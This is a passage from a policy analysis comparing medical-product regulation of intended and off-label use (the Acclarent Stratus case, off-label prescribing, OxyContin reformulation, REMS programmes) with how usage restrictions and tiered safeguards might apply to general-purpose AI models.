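- **Demonstrations.** At a conference that Acclarent paid for, one of its advisers showed surgeons how saline escaped at once and explained that Kenalog would seep out slowly.
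- **Sales.** Representatives learned to ask leading questions so that surgeons would bring up steroids themselves. This mattered because the FDA does not generally hold a firm's answer to an unsolicited question against it.
- **Training.** Surgeons usually practised with Kenalog or with coffee creamer, which looks like it.
- **Actual use.** Most surgeons used Stratus with Kenalog or another drug, as Acclarent told the FDA in 2010.

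The trial judge told the jury in 2016 that neither knowing about doctors' unapproved uses nor truthful promotion was enough on its own to convict. The jury acquitted Facteau and Fabian of conspiracy and wire fraud but convicted them on ten counts of distributing an adulterated or misbranded device. These were misdemeanours because the jury found no intent to defraud or mislead. It also rejected the prosecution's theories that the labelling was misleading or lacked adequate directions. The offence was selling Stratus for a use that the FDA had not cleared. The judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000.

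The First Circuit upheld the convictions of Acclarent's executives in December 2023. The executives had relied on a 2012 ruling in which another appeals court threw out a salesman's conviction because prosecutors had, in effect, punished him for what he said. The First Circuit said the case against them also rested on the product's design and the company's internal strategy, and that "this was not a close case". On 7 October 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, according to Law360's *High Court Denies Petition Filed By Executives Convicted Of Off-Label Marketing* (2024).

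Critics of the prosecution, such as the Washington Legal Foundation in *United States v. Facteau* (2023), stress that the jury did not find that either man had made false statements or meant to deceive anyone. The surgeons were also free to use a cleared device with a steroid. But the company had skipped the step that would have tested whether the steroid treatment was safe, and it earned $33.5 million from Stratus between 2008 and 2011.

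The prosecution's reasoning about the pores resembles the test by Tschantz and colleagues, in which an auditor can rule out a purpose that does not explain what somebody did. A firm that wanted to keep a sinus moist for two weeks would not choose pores that let the saline out at once. The design was strong but not conclusive evidence, since one of the company's advisers testified that he used saline in about 15% of his procedures with the device. The specification was stronger evidence because it stated the purpose outright.

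Stratus could not detect the difference between a steroid and saline, and nobody argued that it should have. The FDA infers the manufacturer's purpose from its conduct and does not require the product to detect each user's purpose. This makes the FDA's rules much easier to apply than a rule requiring a model to work out why a customer wants a stress score. They also leave a gap, because a manufacturer with an honest purpose has no control over a customer with a different one.

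### Intended purpose in EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 gives the manufacturer's own statements more weight. It defines intended purpose as the use for which a device is intended according to the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and clinical evaluation. The list does not include the device's design or private correspondence.

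In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under the previous law. BioSemi sold a system that recorded human brain activity and said it was not for medical use. A competitor argued that the system was a medical device anyway because of what it measured. The court held that the system was a medical device only if its manufacturer intended it for a medical purpose.

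Under EU law, a device's intended purpose depends on the manufacturer's sales materials as well as its label, so a manufacturer can't escape the rules by writing a narrow label. The regulation also forbids manufacturers to suggest uses outside the purpose the device was assessed for. Acclarent's sales sheets would therefore probably have caused it trouble in Europe if it had lacked authorisation for the steroid there. The size of the device's pores would have mattered less. After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must look for systematic off-label use in its clinical follow-up, to check that the stated purpose is still correct.

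### What would count as evidence about a model

A regulator could ask the same questions about an AI developer, for example to decide whether the developer intends a model that accepts audio to be used for diagnosing depression, which would make the model a medical device. Only some of the developer's conduct would be evidence of that intent, because the rest would fit almost any purpose.

| Conduct | Points to diagnosing depression | Fits almost any purpose |
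|---|---|---|
| Training | Fine-tuning on patient interviews labelled with diagnoses | Training on a broad collection of text and audio that includes medical material |
| Published scores | Accuracy at detecting depression, compared with psychiatrists | One medical exam among fifty general tests |
| Marketing | Demonstrations to clinics with patients' recordings | "Works with any audio" |
| Distribution | Free access for psychiatric practices | The same sign-up page and price for everyone |

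Training a model on a task is the closest counterpart to the pores in Acclarent's device. Training costs money, and a developer with no interest in depression would have little reason to collect thousands of diagnosed interviews. The developer might still have used them to help the model understand slow or quiet speech, so an investigator could check its internal plans, as prosecutors did with Acclarent's. A test score is weaker evidence, because developers also measure abilities that worry them. A developer may publish a high biology score as a warning rather than an advertisement, so it matters whether the score appears in a safety report or a sales presentation.

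A usage policy that forbids medical use would be some evidence that the developer does not intend its product for medical use, but regulators could still decide that it does. If the developer's sales team were demonstrating the product to clinics, the policy would be weak evidence, like a "not for human consumption" label on synthetic marijuana.

The same method could apply outside medicine. Training data that paired call-centre agents' calls with their appraisal grades would be good evidence that the developer intended its model for staff appraisals. So would the work of the engineers in the earlier example who help a call centre design its appraisal dashboard. The log of a request for a stress score would not show whether the developer had that intention.

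### Whether "for anything" is an intended use

A developer might answer that it intends its model for no particular use, which is a reasonable position in medicine. US law defines a device partly by its intended use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and a firm that sells writing paper does not intend it for diagnosis just because some doctors take notes on it. The recitals to the EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise exclude general-purpose software, even when a hospital uses it.

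But a general description can also include a specific purpose. "Ask it anything" says little about medicine, but adding "including what your symptoms mean" makes it a medical claim. The 2021 limit on knowledge would not protect a developer whose model had no authorised medical use, so the FDA could count the developer's knowledge of what its customers do as evidence of intent, along with any other evidence.

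How much that knowledge proves would depend on what share of customers use the product for medical purposes. The glove manufacturer had one customer, which bought only for medical purposes. If 2% of a model's customers were clinics and the rest were shops, banks and schools, the developer's knowledge of the clinics would show very little about why it sells the model, but if 90% were clinics, it would be hard to believe the developer's claim that the model is "for anything".

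A general-purpose design also gives less evidence of intended use. The pores were evidence of Acclarent's intent because they suited one liquid and not the other. A model that handles audio equally well for a clinic, an airline and a call centre provides no such evidence. An intended-use rule would therefore be easier to apply to fine-tuned versions and finished products than to the general-purpose model underneath. The software firm that sells a "depression score" to clinics has its own intended use, whatever the developer had in mind, as a distributor does under the FDA's rule.

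### Approval before release

Some scholars would go further and require approval before a company releases certain AI systems. Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency with this power in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). The case for it is much the same as the case for FDA review of drugs. Penalties after a sale come too late for people the product has already harmed. A company that cannot sell without evidence has a strong reason to produce it, and someone outside the company checks it.

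The main difficulty in applying this approach to AI is that regulators approve products for particular uses. A trial can test whether a drug lowers blood pressure in adults at a given dose, but no trial can show that a model is safe and effective for every use. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell argue in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that this kind of regulation fits advanced AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. Testing every use separately would be a huge task. One commenter told the FDA that it was already unreasonable to expect studies and applications for every intended use of a medical product.

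The shorter 510(k) route would have the opposite problem. It requires two products to have the same intended use, and any two models "for anything" would meet that requirement, even if people used them very differently.

An agency could instead approve models based on their capabilities, but like any capability rule, this would not distinguish a model's use in a clinic from its use in a call centre. Or it could approve particular products, such as the depression score. The FDA already does this for medical devices. The software firm that sells the score would then be responsible for getting it approved.

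Even approval for a named use would not limit the customer to that use unless a separate rule did. Once the FDA had cleared Stratus for use with saline, any surgeon could lawfully fill it with a steroid, and it was up to the surgeon to judge whether that was right for the patient.

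## Off-label prescribing and the person who judges the purpose

Surgeons could lawfully put a steroid in the Stratus balloon because US law divides decisions about what a medical product is for between the FDA and clinicians. The FDA authorises stated uses and the manufacturer may promote only those, but a licensed clinician may still choose a use that the authorisation does not cover, known as an off-label use.

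In 1997, Congress wrote clinicians' freedom to use devices off-label into law. Under *Practice of medicine* (2024), section 396 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, federal drug and device law does not "limit or interfere with" a health care practitioner's authority to use "any legally marketed device" on a patient "for any condition or disease", provided the two have a "legitimate health care practitioner-patient relationship". The section preserves both the FDA's power to restrict a device's sale, distribution or labelling and the ban on promoting unapproved uses.

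Section 396 covers only devices, but the FDA and the courts take the same view of drugs. In 2001 the Supreme Court called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating products without interfering in medicine. The states, not the FDA, license and discipline doctors. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* treats section 396 as Congress's acknowledgement that the Constitution leaves the practice of medicine to the states.

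Liability law also relies on the clinician. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug generally meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, rather than each patient. The prescriber, who knows the patient, weighs the risks and explains them. The doctrine does not protect a manufacturer that kept a risk from doctors, because they could not have weighed it.

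Sometimes a manufacturer has to warn people other than the doctor. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) discusses a case about a surgical robot whose manual advised against prostate operations on obese patients. A surgeon performed one anyway, and the patient suffered serious complications. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use their equipment, so a hospital can act on a warning that a surgeon ignores.

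### How common off-label use is, and how well supported

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, matched 160 common drugs to the diagnoses for which US doctors prescribed them in 2001. They estimated that 150 million uses, or 21% of the total, were off-label. About 73% of these had little or no scientific support, so roughly 15% of all uses were both off-label and poorly supported. Rates varied widely between drugs, and 83% of uses of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, were off-label.

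Weak evidence for a use does not show that it harms patients, and as Dartmouth Medicine notes, the study did not assess safety. Eguale and colleagues assessed safety in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), which followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. About 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence, according to Healio (2015).

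Patients had 12.5 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of on-label use and 19.7 per 10,000 of off-label use. After adjustment for differences between patients and drugs, the risk was 44% higher off-label. Nearly all of the increase came from poorly supported uses, for which the risk was 54% higher than on-label (95% confidence interval 37% to 72%). For off-label uses with strong evidence, the estimated risk was 10% higher than on-label (95% confidence interval 12% lower to 38% higher). Eguale and colleagues describe this as the same risk as on-label use, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate increase.

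The study was observational, so doctors may have tried unusual treatments on patients who were already more likely to have problems. The difference was also small in absolute terms. Before adjustment, poorly supported off-label use had about one more adverse event than on-label use for every 1,100 months of treatment.

The researchers could make this comparison because the clinics' electronic records had a field for the reason for each prescription. Most prescribing data is less helpful. In *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025) used a household survey to examine 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. When they counted a prescription as on-label if the drug was approved for any condition the patient had, 25% were off-label. When they required approval for the specific condition linked to the prescription,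 44% were. The drugs and patients were the same in both counts, so the 19-point gap comes entirely from different ways of deciding what each prescription was for.

Blankart and Lichtenberg also found that following the label's list of uses does not guarantee careful prescribing. About 56% of the on-label prescriptions went to patients who had another condition for which the label warned against using the drug, compared with 49% of the off-label ones.

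### What manufacturers may tell prescribers

A manufacturer that promotes an off-label use is recommending something a doctor may lawfully do, so restricting that promotion raises a free-speech problem. The leading case is *United States v. Caronia*, a 2012 Second Circuit ruling that Acclarent's executives later relied on without success.

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for certain patients with narcolepsy. His employer required sales staff to forward doctors' questions about other uses on a form instead of answering them, although doctors it paid to speak about Xyrem could answer. In October 2005, a doctor cooperating with investigators recorded Caronia agreeing that Xyrem could treat chronic pain, fatigue and muscle disorders. A jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug, which in this case meant one whose label lacked adequate directions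 for its intended use.

The Second Circuit threw out the conviction, with one judge dissenting. The majority reasoned that the statute does not expressly ban off-label promotion, and that the regulations mention promotion only as evidence of a drug's intended use. But the prosecutors had told the jury that promoting Xyrem was itself the crime. Under the First Amendment, a limit on truthful commercial speech must directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. The majority doubted that a ban on promotion would directly protect patients, since doctors could still prescribe the drug off-label, and academics and other doctors could say exactly what Caronia had said.

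*Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds* (Brownlee, Taylor and Gould, 2012) quotes the holding, which protects speech promoting the "lawful, off-label use" of an approved drug. The judges assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors could still use such speech as evidence of intent, and prosecutors later did so against Acclarent's executives. Like the FDA's 2021 limit on knowledge, the ruling would do little to protect an AI developer whose model had no authorised medical use.

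In January 2025 the FDA issued final guidance for firms that send doctors scientific information about unapproved uses. It covers journal reprints, clinical guidelines, reference texts and digital resources for clinicians, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communication of Scientific Information* (2025). If a firm follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication "standing alone" as evidence of a new intended use, as RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* reports. This assurance applies only to material for people who prescribe or administer products to individual patients, so a firm that sent the same article to patients could not rely on it. But in March 2026 the FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) still listed the guidance as "not for current implementation",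 because the White House budget office had yet to approve its paperwork requirements.

The FDA has also begun looking for off-label uses that should be added to drug labels. In May 2026 it published *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information* (2026), which asked the public to suggest new uses for approved drugs, especially where no company has a commercial reason to apply. The agency wants uses with compelling evidence, the same dosage form and route as an approved use, and a comparable safety profile. American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Extends Comment Period, Announces Public Workshop on Drug Repurposing* (2026) reports that the agency extended the comment deadline to 11 July.

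In *Off-Label Notes*, Bexis (2026) gives an example of why good uses stay off the label. Doctors have used methotrexate for more than 20 years as a first-line treatment for juvenile dermatomyositis, a disease that affects about three children in a million. The drug is generic, and its makers are not equipped to run the trials needed to change the label. Bexis is a lawyer who often writes briefs for an association of manufacturers, but readers don't have to trust the industry to accept his example. A rule that limited doctors to the label would deny these children a treatment supported by two decades of evidence.

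### The argument from the missing prescriber

General-purpose models also have many valuable uses that no regulator has reviewed, so a developer might ask for the same tolerance that medicine gives to off-label use. The argument against treating the two alike runs as follows:

1. A regulator can't review every use in advance, and some of the uses it has not reviewed are valuable.
2. Medicine can tolerate unreviewed uses because a clinician judges the purpose of each one beforehand. The clinician has relevant training, holds a licence that the state can withdraw, is liable for careless decisions and keeps records.
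3. Many deployers of general-purpose models have nobody in that position.
4. Medicine's tolerance of off-label use therefore doesn't justify giving those deployers the same freedom.

The argument matters only for uses that can do serious harm and whose acceptability depends on their purpose. It does not make the developer responsible for judging each use, and a deployer's freedom might have some other justification. For example, anyone can buy aspirin and take it for a purpose that is not on the packet, because aspirin is safe enough to sell without a prescription. Many uses of a model, such as drafting emails, need a gatekeeper even less.

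The second premise also leaves out the clinician's duty to the patient, who bears the risk of a bad decision. Training and a licence are less reassuring when the clinician's loyalty is divided, as with the physician who referred patients to his own practice. A deployer who judges a use of AI may owe no such duty to the person it affects.

### Hospitals, employers, consumers and anonymous accounts

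How much of the prescriber's role a deployer can fill varies a great deal, as the stress score illustrates.

| Who decides on the use | Relevant training | Licence to lose | Liability | Record of the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital doctor | In medicine, but often not in AI | Yes | Malpractice law | Usually, in the patient's notes |
| A call-centre manager | Rarely | No | Mostly falls on the employer | Only if the employer keeps one |
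| A consumer at home | Rarely | No | For some harm to others | Rarely |
| The holder of an anonymous account | Unknown | Unknown | Only if somebody can identify the person | At most, what the person typed |

The hospital's use is the closest to off-label prescribing. A doctor who uses the score to help diagnose depression has examined the patient, can ignore the score and has to justify the treatment. But section 396 protects the use of legally marketed devices, so it does not clearly cover a general-purpose model that nobody has authorised as a device. It also refers to a practitioner and a patient, whereas an administrator who ran the model over every recorded call to the hospital to look for staff under strain would be acting as an employer.

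At the call centre, the manager knows the purpose best, and the company may be liable for an unlawful appraisal. But the manager is judging a use that benefits the company at the agents' expense. A doctor employed by the company would have training and a licence but might face the same conflict of interest. The airline is better placed if a doctor with the authority to ground pilots decides how to use the score, because both the pilot and the passengers have an interest in an accurate answer.

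A consumer who scores his own voice out of curiosity judges the use and bears the risk himself, much like someone buying aspirin. He may misread the result, but the decision is his. If he uploads recordings of his wife's calls to find out whether she is lying, she bears the risk, and nobody with a duty to her has approved the use.

When an account is anonymous, the developer does not know which of these people is asking. The account holder may be a psychiatrist, but neither the patient nor a licensing board could trace a bad decision to him through the account. The developer's log might contain a stated purpose, but nobody would be answerable for its truth. Of the four cases, this is where the comparison with off-label prescribing least supports leaving the judgement to the user.

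### Prescribers judge poorly too

An obvious objection is that doctors judge uses less well than the argument requires. In the data that Radley and colleagues used, nearly three-quarters of off-label uses had little or no scientific support. American Medical News (2009) reported a national survey in which physicians correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. If medicine tolerates gatekeepers who often don't know that they are prescribing off label, it is hard to see why AI deployers should need better ones.

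Some of this evidence is less damaging than it looks, because a doctor can know the research on methotrexate without knowing what its label says, and the research matters more for the patient. Banning off-label use may also be worse than relying on fallible doctors. A ban covering the 160 drugs would have prevented about 40 million well-supported uses in 2001, along with about 110 million poorly supported ones. But neither point explains why 73% of the off-label uses were poorly supported, so the claim that training alone makes it safe to let doctors prescribe off-label is weak.

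The better reply is that prescribers are answerable, so other people can find their mistakes and change their behaviour. Eguale and colleagues could identify the riskier uses because doctors had recorded what they were treating. A 2021 Chinese law permits off-label prescribing on conditions that include supporting evidence and the patient's consent. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one maternity hospital's obstetrics department, the share of off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 8.3% to 2.5% among outpatients and from 30% to 9% among inpatients between the first half of 2021 and the first half of 2022. This comparison covers one department and has no control group, so it can't prove that the law caused the fall, but it does show that prescribing can improve quickly.

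Hospitals can also have a second person judge the purpose of a prescription. *Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* followed patients at five public hospitals in Catalonia in 2011 and 2012. Doctors sent requests for off-label drugs to the hospital pharmacy, and the study included only uses that a medical director had authorised and the patient had agreed to. Each request recorded the intended use and the reasons for it, so researchers could compare them with the outcome.

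The argument is therefore stronger if it rests more on the prescriber's accountability than on their expertise. Accountability is also easier to reproduce outside medicine. A call centre can't easily turn its managers into experts on vocal stress, but it can name one person who must approve each use of the scores, record the purpose and answer for a false entry. That person might still judge badly or side with the employer, but an inspector would know whom to question.

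### When the clinician can't judge the tool

The off-label system should work best for AI-enabled medical devices, because the deployer has a licensed clinician, but Davis doubts that this is enough. Doctors must base an off-label decision on sound evidence, but a medical licence requires no knowledge of AI, and doctors often can't find out how a device reached its result. Some may not even know that they are using AI. For 15 of the 119 devices in a study Davis cites, manufacturers advertised AI features that the FDA's clearance documents did not mention.

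*Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes how an unreviewed use could develop without anyone deciding to adopt it. The FDA cleared Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke to flag brain scans that may show a stroke, so that a doctor looks at them sooner. The software only sends a notification, but to pick out those scans its model must have learned something close to diagnosis. If doctors notice that the flags are usually right, they may gradually come to treat a flag as a diagnosis. Each doctor would still be formally in charge, but nobody would have tested the software for diagnosis.

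The freedom to use products off-label makes less sense if the clinician stops exercising judgement. Davis suggests that a surgeon who hands over control to an AI system during an unapproved operation may no longer be practising medicine within the meaning of state law. The same concern applies to a doctor who accepts every AI flag. Kim cites research in which incorrect AI advice distorted doctors' decisions much more than correct advice improved them.

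Clinicians can predict the result of a new use for some products but not others. Kim uses a distinction that Krishnamoorthy, Sjoding and Wiens drew in 2024 between mechanistic and empirical evaluation. A doctor can evaluate a new use of a catheter mechanistically, by comparing its width and flow rate with the vein. Nobody could have predicted from the purpose of Adderall, a drug for attention disorders, that it would reduce appetite. Doctors learned this empirically, by observing patients, and one of them then prescribed it to about 800 children for weight loss. AI models resemble drugs in this respect, so Kim argues that they need testing in real clinics. Drug trials also establish safe doses, which somewhat limits the danger of later off-label use. An AI device that reaches the market without a trial has no equivalent limit.

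The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, 96% of them through the 510(k) route, which often requires no clinical testing. It can therefore be uncertain how well a device will work in a new setting, even for its intended use. In a 2022 review that Kim cites, 70 of 86 AI systems for reading medical images did worse on data from outside the datasets used to build them. A doctor who uses such a system on a new kind of patient has little evidence to guide the decision.

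Both scholars would give manufacturers more of the work. Davis would require them to consider foreseeable off-label uses before approval and describe the dangers in the manual, for hospitals as well as doctors. This is feasible for a surgical robot, which has a limited number of foreseeable uses. The developer of a general-purpose model could describe a few dangerous uses, but a list of all the foreseeable ones would be too long to read.

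Kim proposes that Congress let the FDA reject a 510(k) application because of uses other than the one the manufacturer names, since many AI devices can do more than their stated purpose requires. The FDA could then have questioned the stroke software's capacity for diagnosis before doctors relied on it. The proposal would be much harder to apply to a product built on a general-purpose model, because almost everything the model can do is outside any one stated purpose. A software firm could answer the objection by restricting its depression score to one task and one kind of customer, but the restriction would have to be in the product or the terms of access, since the underlying model could still do everything else.

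## Safeguards in the product and checks on the user

Drug regulators have long used both kinds of restriction. They encouraged makers of opioid painkillers to produce pills that are hard to misuse. For some drugs that cause birth defects or blood disorders, they required doctors, patients and pharmacies to register before a patient could get the drug. AI developers now apply both approaches to the same model.

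### A pill that is hard to crush

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid oxycodone that Purdue Pharma began selling in 1996. Each pill releases its dose over 12 hours only if swallowed whole, and the most dangerous misuse began with crushing it. In April 2010 Purdue introduced a version that is hard to break, crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one. The new pill relieved pain just as well for patients who swallowed it.

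In a US government household survey, self-reported misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Over the same years, deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, after a decade of little change.

The two trends could have separate causes, since states were also closing clinics that sold prescriptions and setting up databases to track them. To isolate the effect of the new pill, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states. Every state got the new pill at once, but it should have mattered more where more people had misused the old one. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Their basic model is

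Y(s, t) = α(s) + γ(t) + δ(t) · M(s) + ε(s, t),

where Y is heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s and year t, and M is the state's rate of misuse before the change. The term α absorbs lasting differences between states, γ absorbs whatever happened nationally in a given year, and ε is what remains. The quantity of interest is δ, which shows how much more heroin deaths had risen since 2009 in a state with one percentage point more initial misuse. If the new pill drove people to heroin, δ should stay near zero until 2010 and then climb.

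Heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in high-misuse and low-misuse states before 2010, but rose faster in high-misuse states from the year after. Each percentage-point fall in misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. For illustration, a 40% fall in misuse would mean about 1.4 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island and 0.3 in Illinois. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the rise in heroin deaths roughly cancelled the fall in deaths from other opioids.

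Alpert and colleagues also tested whether a broader crackdown on painkillers could explain the result. Earlier misuse of OxyContin predicted the growth in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. Leaving out Florida, which had closed many of its prescription-selling clinics in 2010 and 2011, made little difference. Other researchers had objected that heroin use was rising before 2010, but the slow rise in deaths from 2007 doesn't account for such a sharp break in 2010. The estimate that the new pill caused up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths by 2013 is less certain, because it extends a comparison between states to the whole country.

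Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, relied more on timing, using statistical methods to find the date when a trend changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, the month Purdue withdrew the old pill, and heroin deaths began climbing in September. Heroin deaths rose more in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. They concluded that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the new pill prevented.

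In September 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers to review a decade of evidence on the new pill. Most accepted that it had reduced snorting and injection of OxyContin, but most did not think the evidence showed fewer overdoses.

The benefit of stopping one person from misusing a product can be written as

H − s · H′,

where H is the expected harm from misusing the product, s is the chance that the person switches to a substitute, and H′ is the expected harm from the substitute. If heroin were four times as deadly as OxyContin, the benefit would disappear once one person in four switched. In a survey of 153 OxyContin users that Alpert and colleagues cite, a third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those had chosen heroin, which is about 23% of the whole group. The survey was small and covered people in treatment, but it shows that a minority who switch can undo the gain from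 everyone else.

The FDA nevertheless made abuse-deterrent opioids a priority, and by 2018 five states had required insurers to cover them. Evans and colleagues warned that such benefits are "easily undone when readily available substitutes exist".

### Manner and purpose

Buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to treat opioid addiction, is a more precise example of a safeguard in the product. Some versions also contain naloxone, which blocks the effects of opioids. Patients take the medicine under the tongue, where the body absorbs too little naloxone to matter. If someone dependent on opioids injects it instead, the naloxone takes effect and can bring on withdrawal.

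The product's effects therefore depend on the manner of use, meaning what a person physically does with it, and not on the purpose, meaning what the person is trying to achieve. A pill's structure or chemistry can respond to crushing and injecting, which are physical events, but not to the user's purpose. Two people who swallow the same pill, one to treat pain and the other to get high, absorb the same dose in the same way.

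A safeguard against one way of using a product can stand in well for a safeguard against a forbidden purpose if hardly anyone with a permitted purpose uses the product that way. AI products can also respond to how they are used, such as how many files a customer uploads or which computers an agent connects to, but permitted and forbidden uses of AI products often overlap more in these respects.

| Safeguard | Manner of use that it limits | Permitted uses that it also limits | Forbidden uses that it misses |
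|---|---|---|---|
| Reformulated OxyContin | Crushing or dissolving the pill | Almost none | Swallowing pills to get high |
| Buprenorphine with naloxone | Injecting the medicine | Almost none | Taking somebody else's medicine under the tongue |
| An agent that won't attack outside computers | Connecting to a live target | Security tests that the target's owner has approved | Preparing an attack on a private copy |
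| A daily limit on stress scores | Uploading thousands of recordings | A large clinic's interviews | Appraisals at a call centre with 20 staff |

The safeguards in the two medicines place little burden on legitimate patients, because no patient needs to crush OxyContin or inject buprenorphine. A limit on live targets hinders security testers a great deal, because testing live systems is part of their job. The limit on stress scores is the weakest of the four, because the number of recordings depends on the customer's size and has little to do with what the scores are for.

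### Registering everyone before the pharmacy supplies the drug

In 2007 Congress authorised the FDA to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for a drug whose benefits outweigh its risks only if people take extra precautions. Some programmes require only information for patients or doctors, while the strictest ones control who can get the drug.

Isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, has one of the strictest programmes because it can cause serious birth defects. Under the programme, called iPLEDGE, a patient who could become pregnant gets the drug as follows:

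1. The doctor registers with the programme and certifies that they understand the risk and will follow the rules.
2. The doctor explains the risk to the patient, who signs a consent form, and then enrols the patient in a central database.
3. The patient has pregnancy tests before starting and agrees to use contraception or abstain from sex.
4. Each month, the patient takes another test and the doctor enters the result.
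5. A pharmacy that has also registered checks the database and supplies the drug only if the database authorises it, for at most 30 days at a time.

With an ordinary prescription, the prescriber is the main check. Here the pharmacist must refuse to fill even a valid prescription if the doctor has not entered a test result, so the doctor can't skip the test without someone else finding out.

All of these conditions concern facts that somebody can document, such as a registration or a test result, and none concerns the purpose of the prescription. For example, the FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 under a similar programme for a painful complication of leprosy. The drug had caused thousands of birth defects around 1960, mostly outside the United States, and the programme was meant to keep it away from pregnancies. Leprosy is rare in the United States, and doctors soon prescribed thalidomide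 mainly for cancer, years before the FDA approved it for a blood cancer in 2006. The programme did not prevent this and was not meant to, since a cancer patient who met the conditions was as safe with regard to pregnancy as a leprosy patient.

### What the programmes achieve and what they cost

There is limited evidence that restricted distribution works. iPLEDGE replaced a looser programme in 2006, but the rate of pregnancies during treatment did not fall significantly among patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large health system in California. Pregnancies on isotretinoin are uncommon, so a study of one health system could miss a modest improvement. In 2013 the inspector general of the US health department examined 49 REMS programmes and reported that the FDA had found only seven to be meeting all their goals. The inspector general also criticised the FDA for lacking the data to tell whether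 the programmes made drugs safer.

Programmes that rely on a doctor's word can miss prescriptions that break their rules. Fast-acting fentanyl products are for cancer patients whose bodies are already used to strong opioids, because the dose can kill anyone else. Doctors who joined the REMS programme for these products had to acknowledge this condition. The problem came to light only through insurance records, kept outside the programme for another reason, which suggested that at least a third of the patients who received the products did not meet the condition. In 2020 the FDA tightened the programme so that doctors must document the patient's tolerance with each prescription.

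The programmes also burden people who follow the rules. When iPLEDGE moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients and pharmacists could not get into their accounts, and patients missed treatment. By law, such requirements must not be "unduly burdensome on patient access", particularly for people who have serious illnesses or live far from a doctor.

That concern helped to end the programme for clozapine, an antipsychotic that can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. Clozapine occasionally causes a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so pharmacies could not supply it unless someone had reported the patient's blood tests. In November 2024, the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the requirements were not necessary for safe use. The FDA stopped expecting people to comply in February 2025 and removed the programme in June. It concluded that the programme was no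 longer needed for the drug's benefits to outweigh this risk, and that removing it would make treatment easier to get. The label still recommends blood tests, but pharmacies can now supply the drug without a report of the results.

The earlier condition for a worthwhile refusal rule needs another term to cover a check like this one. With the same symbols, and with c for what it costs a permitted user to comply, the check is worth having if

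d · n₁ · H > f · n₀ · V + (1 − f) · n₀ · c.

The share of harmful uses that the check itself prevents is d, and the share of permitted users who go without the product because of the check is f. Once doctors routinely order blood tests without being required to, a rule that blocks untested patients prevents fewer harmful uses, so d falls while f and c stay the same. A check can therefore be justified when a product is new but not later, even though the product is just as dangerous.

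### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

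According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model's safeguards flag many questions about security and biology, which a less capable Claude model then answers. Like the reformulated pill, which resists crushing whatever the reason for it, these safeguards respond to a question's topic rather than its purpose. They hinder many permitted uses. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier version by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, where a vaccine researcher and somebody planning an attack might ask the same question. Anthropic could remove the blocks that caught mostly harmless questions, but for the rest it needed information about who was asking.

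For security work, that information comes from an application. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, each of which relaxes the safeguards further.

| Tier | Work it is for | Who may apply | Maximum number of users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
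| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Approval for security work does not relax the biology safeguards. Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion and any request with "stated malicious intent". Anthropic therefore still considers users' stated purposes, but only as a reason to refuse.

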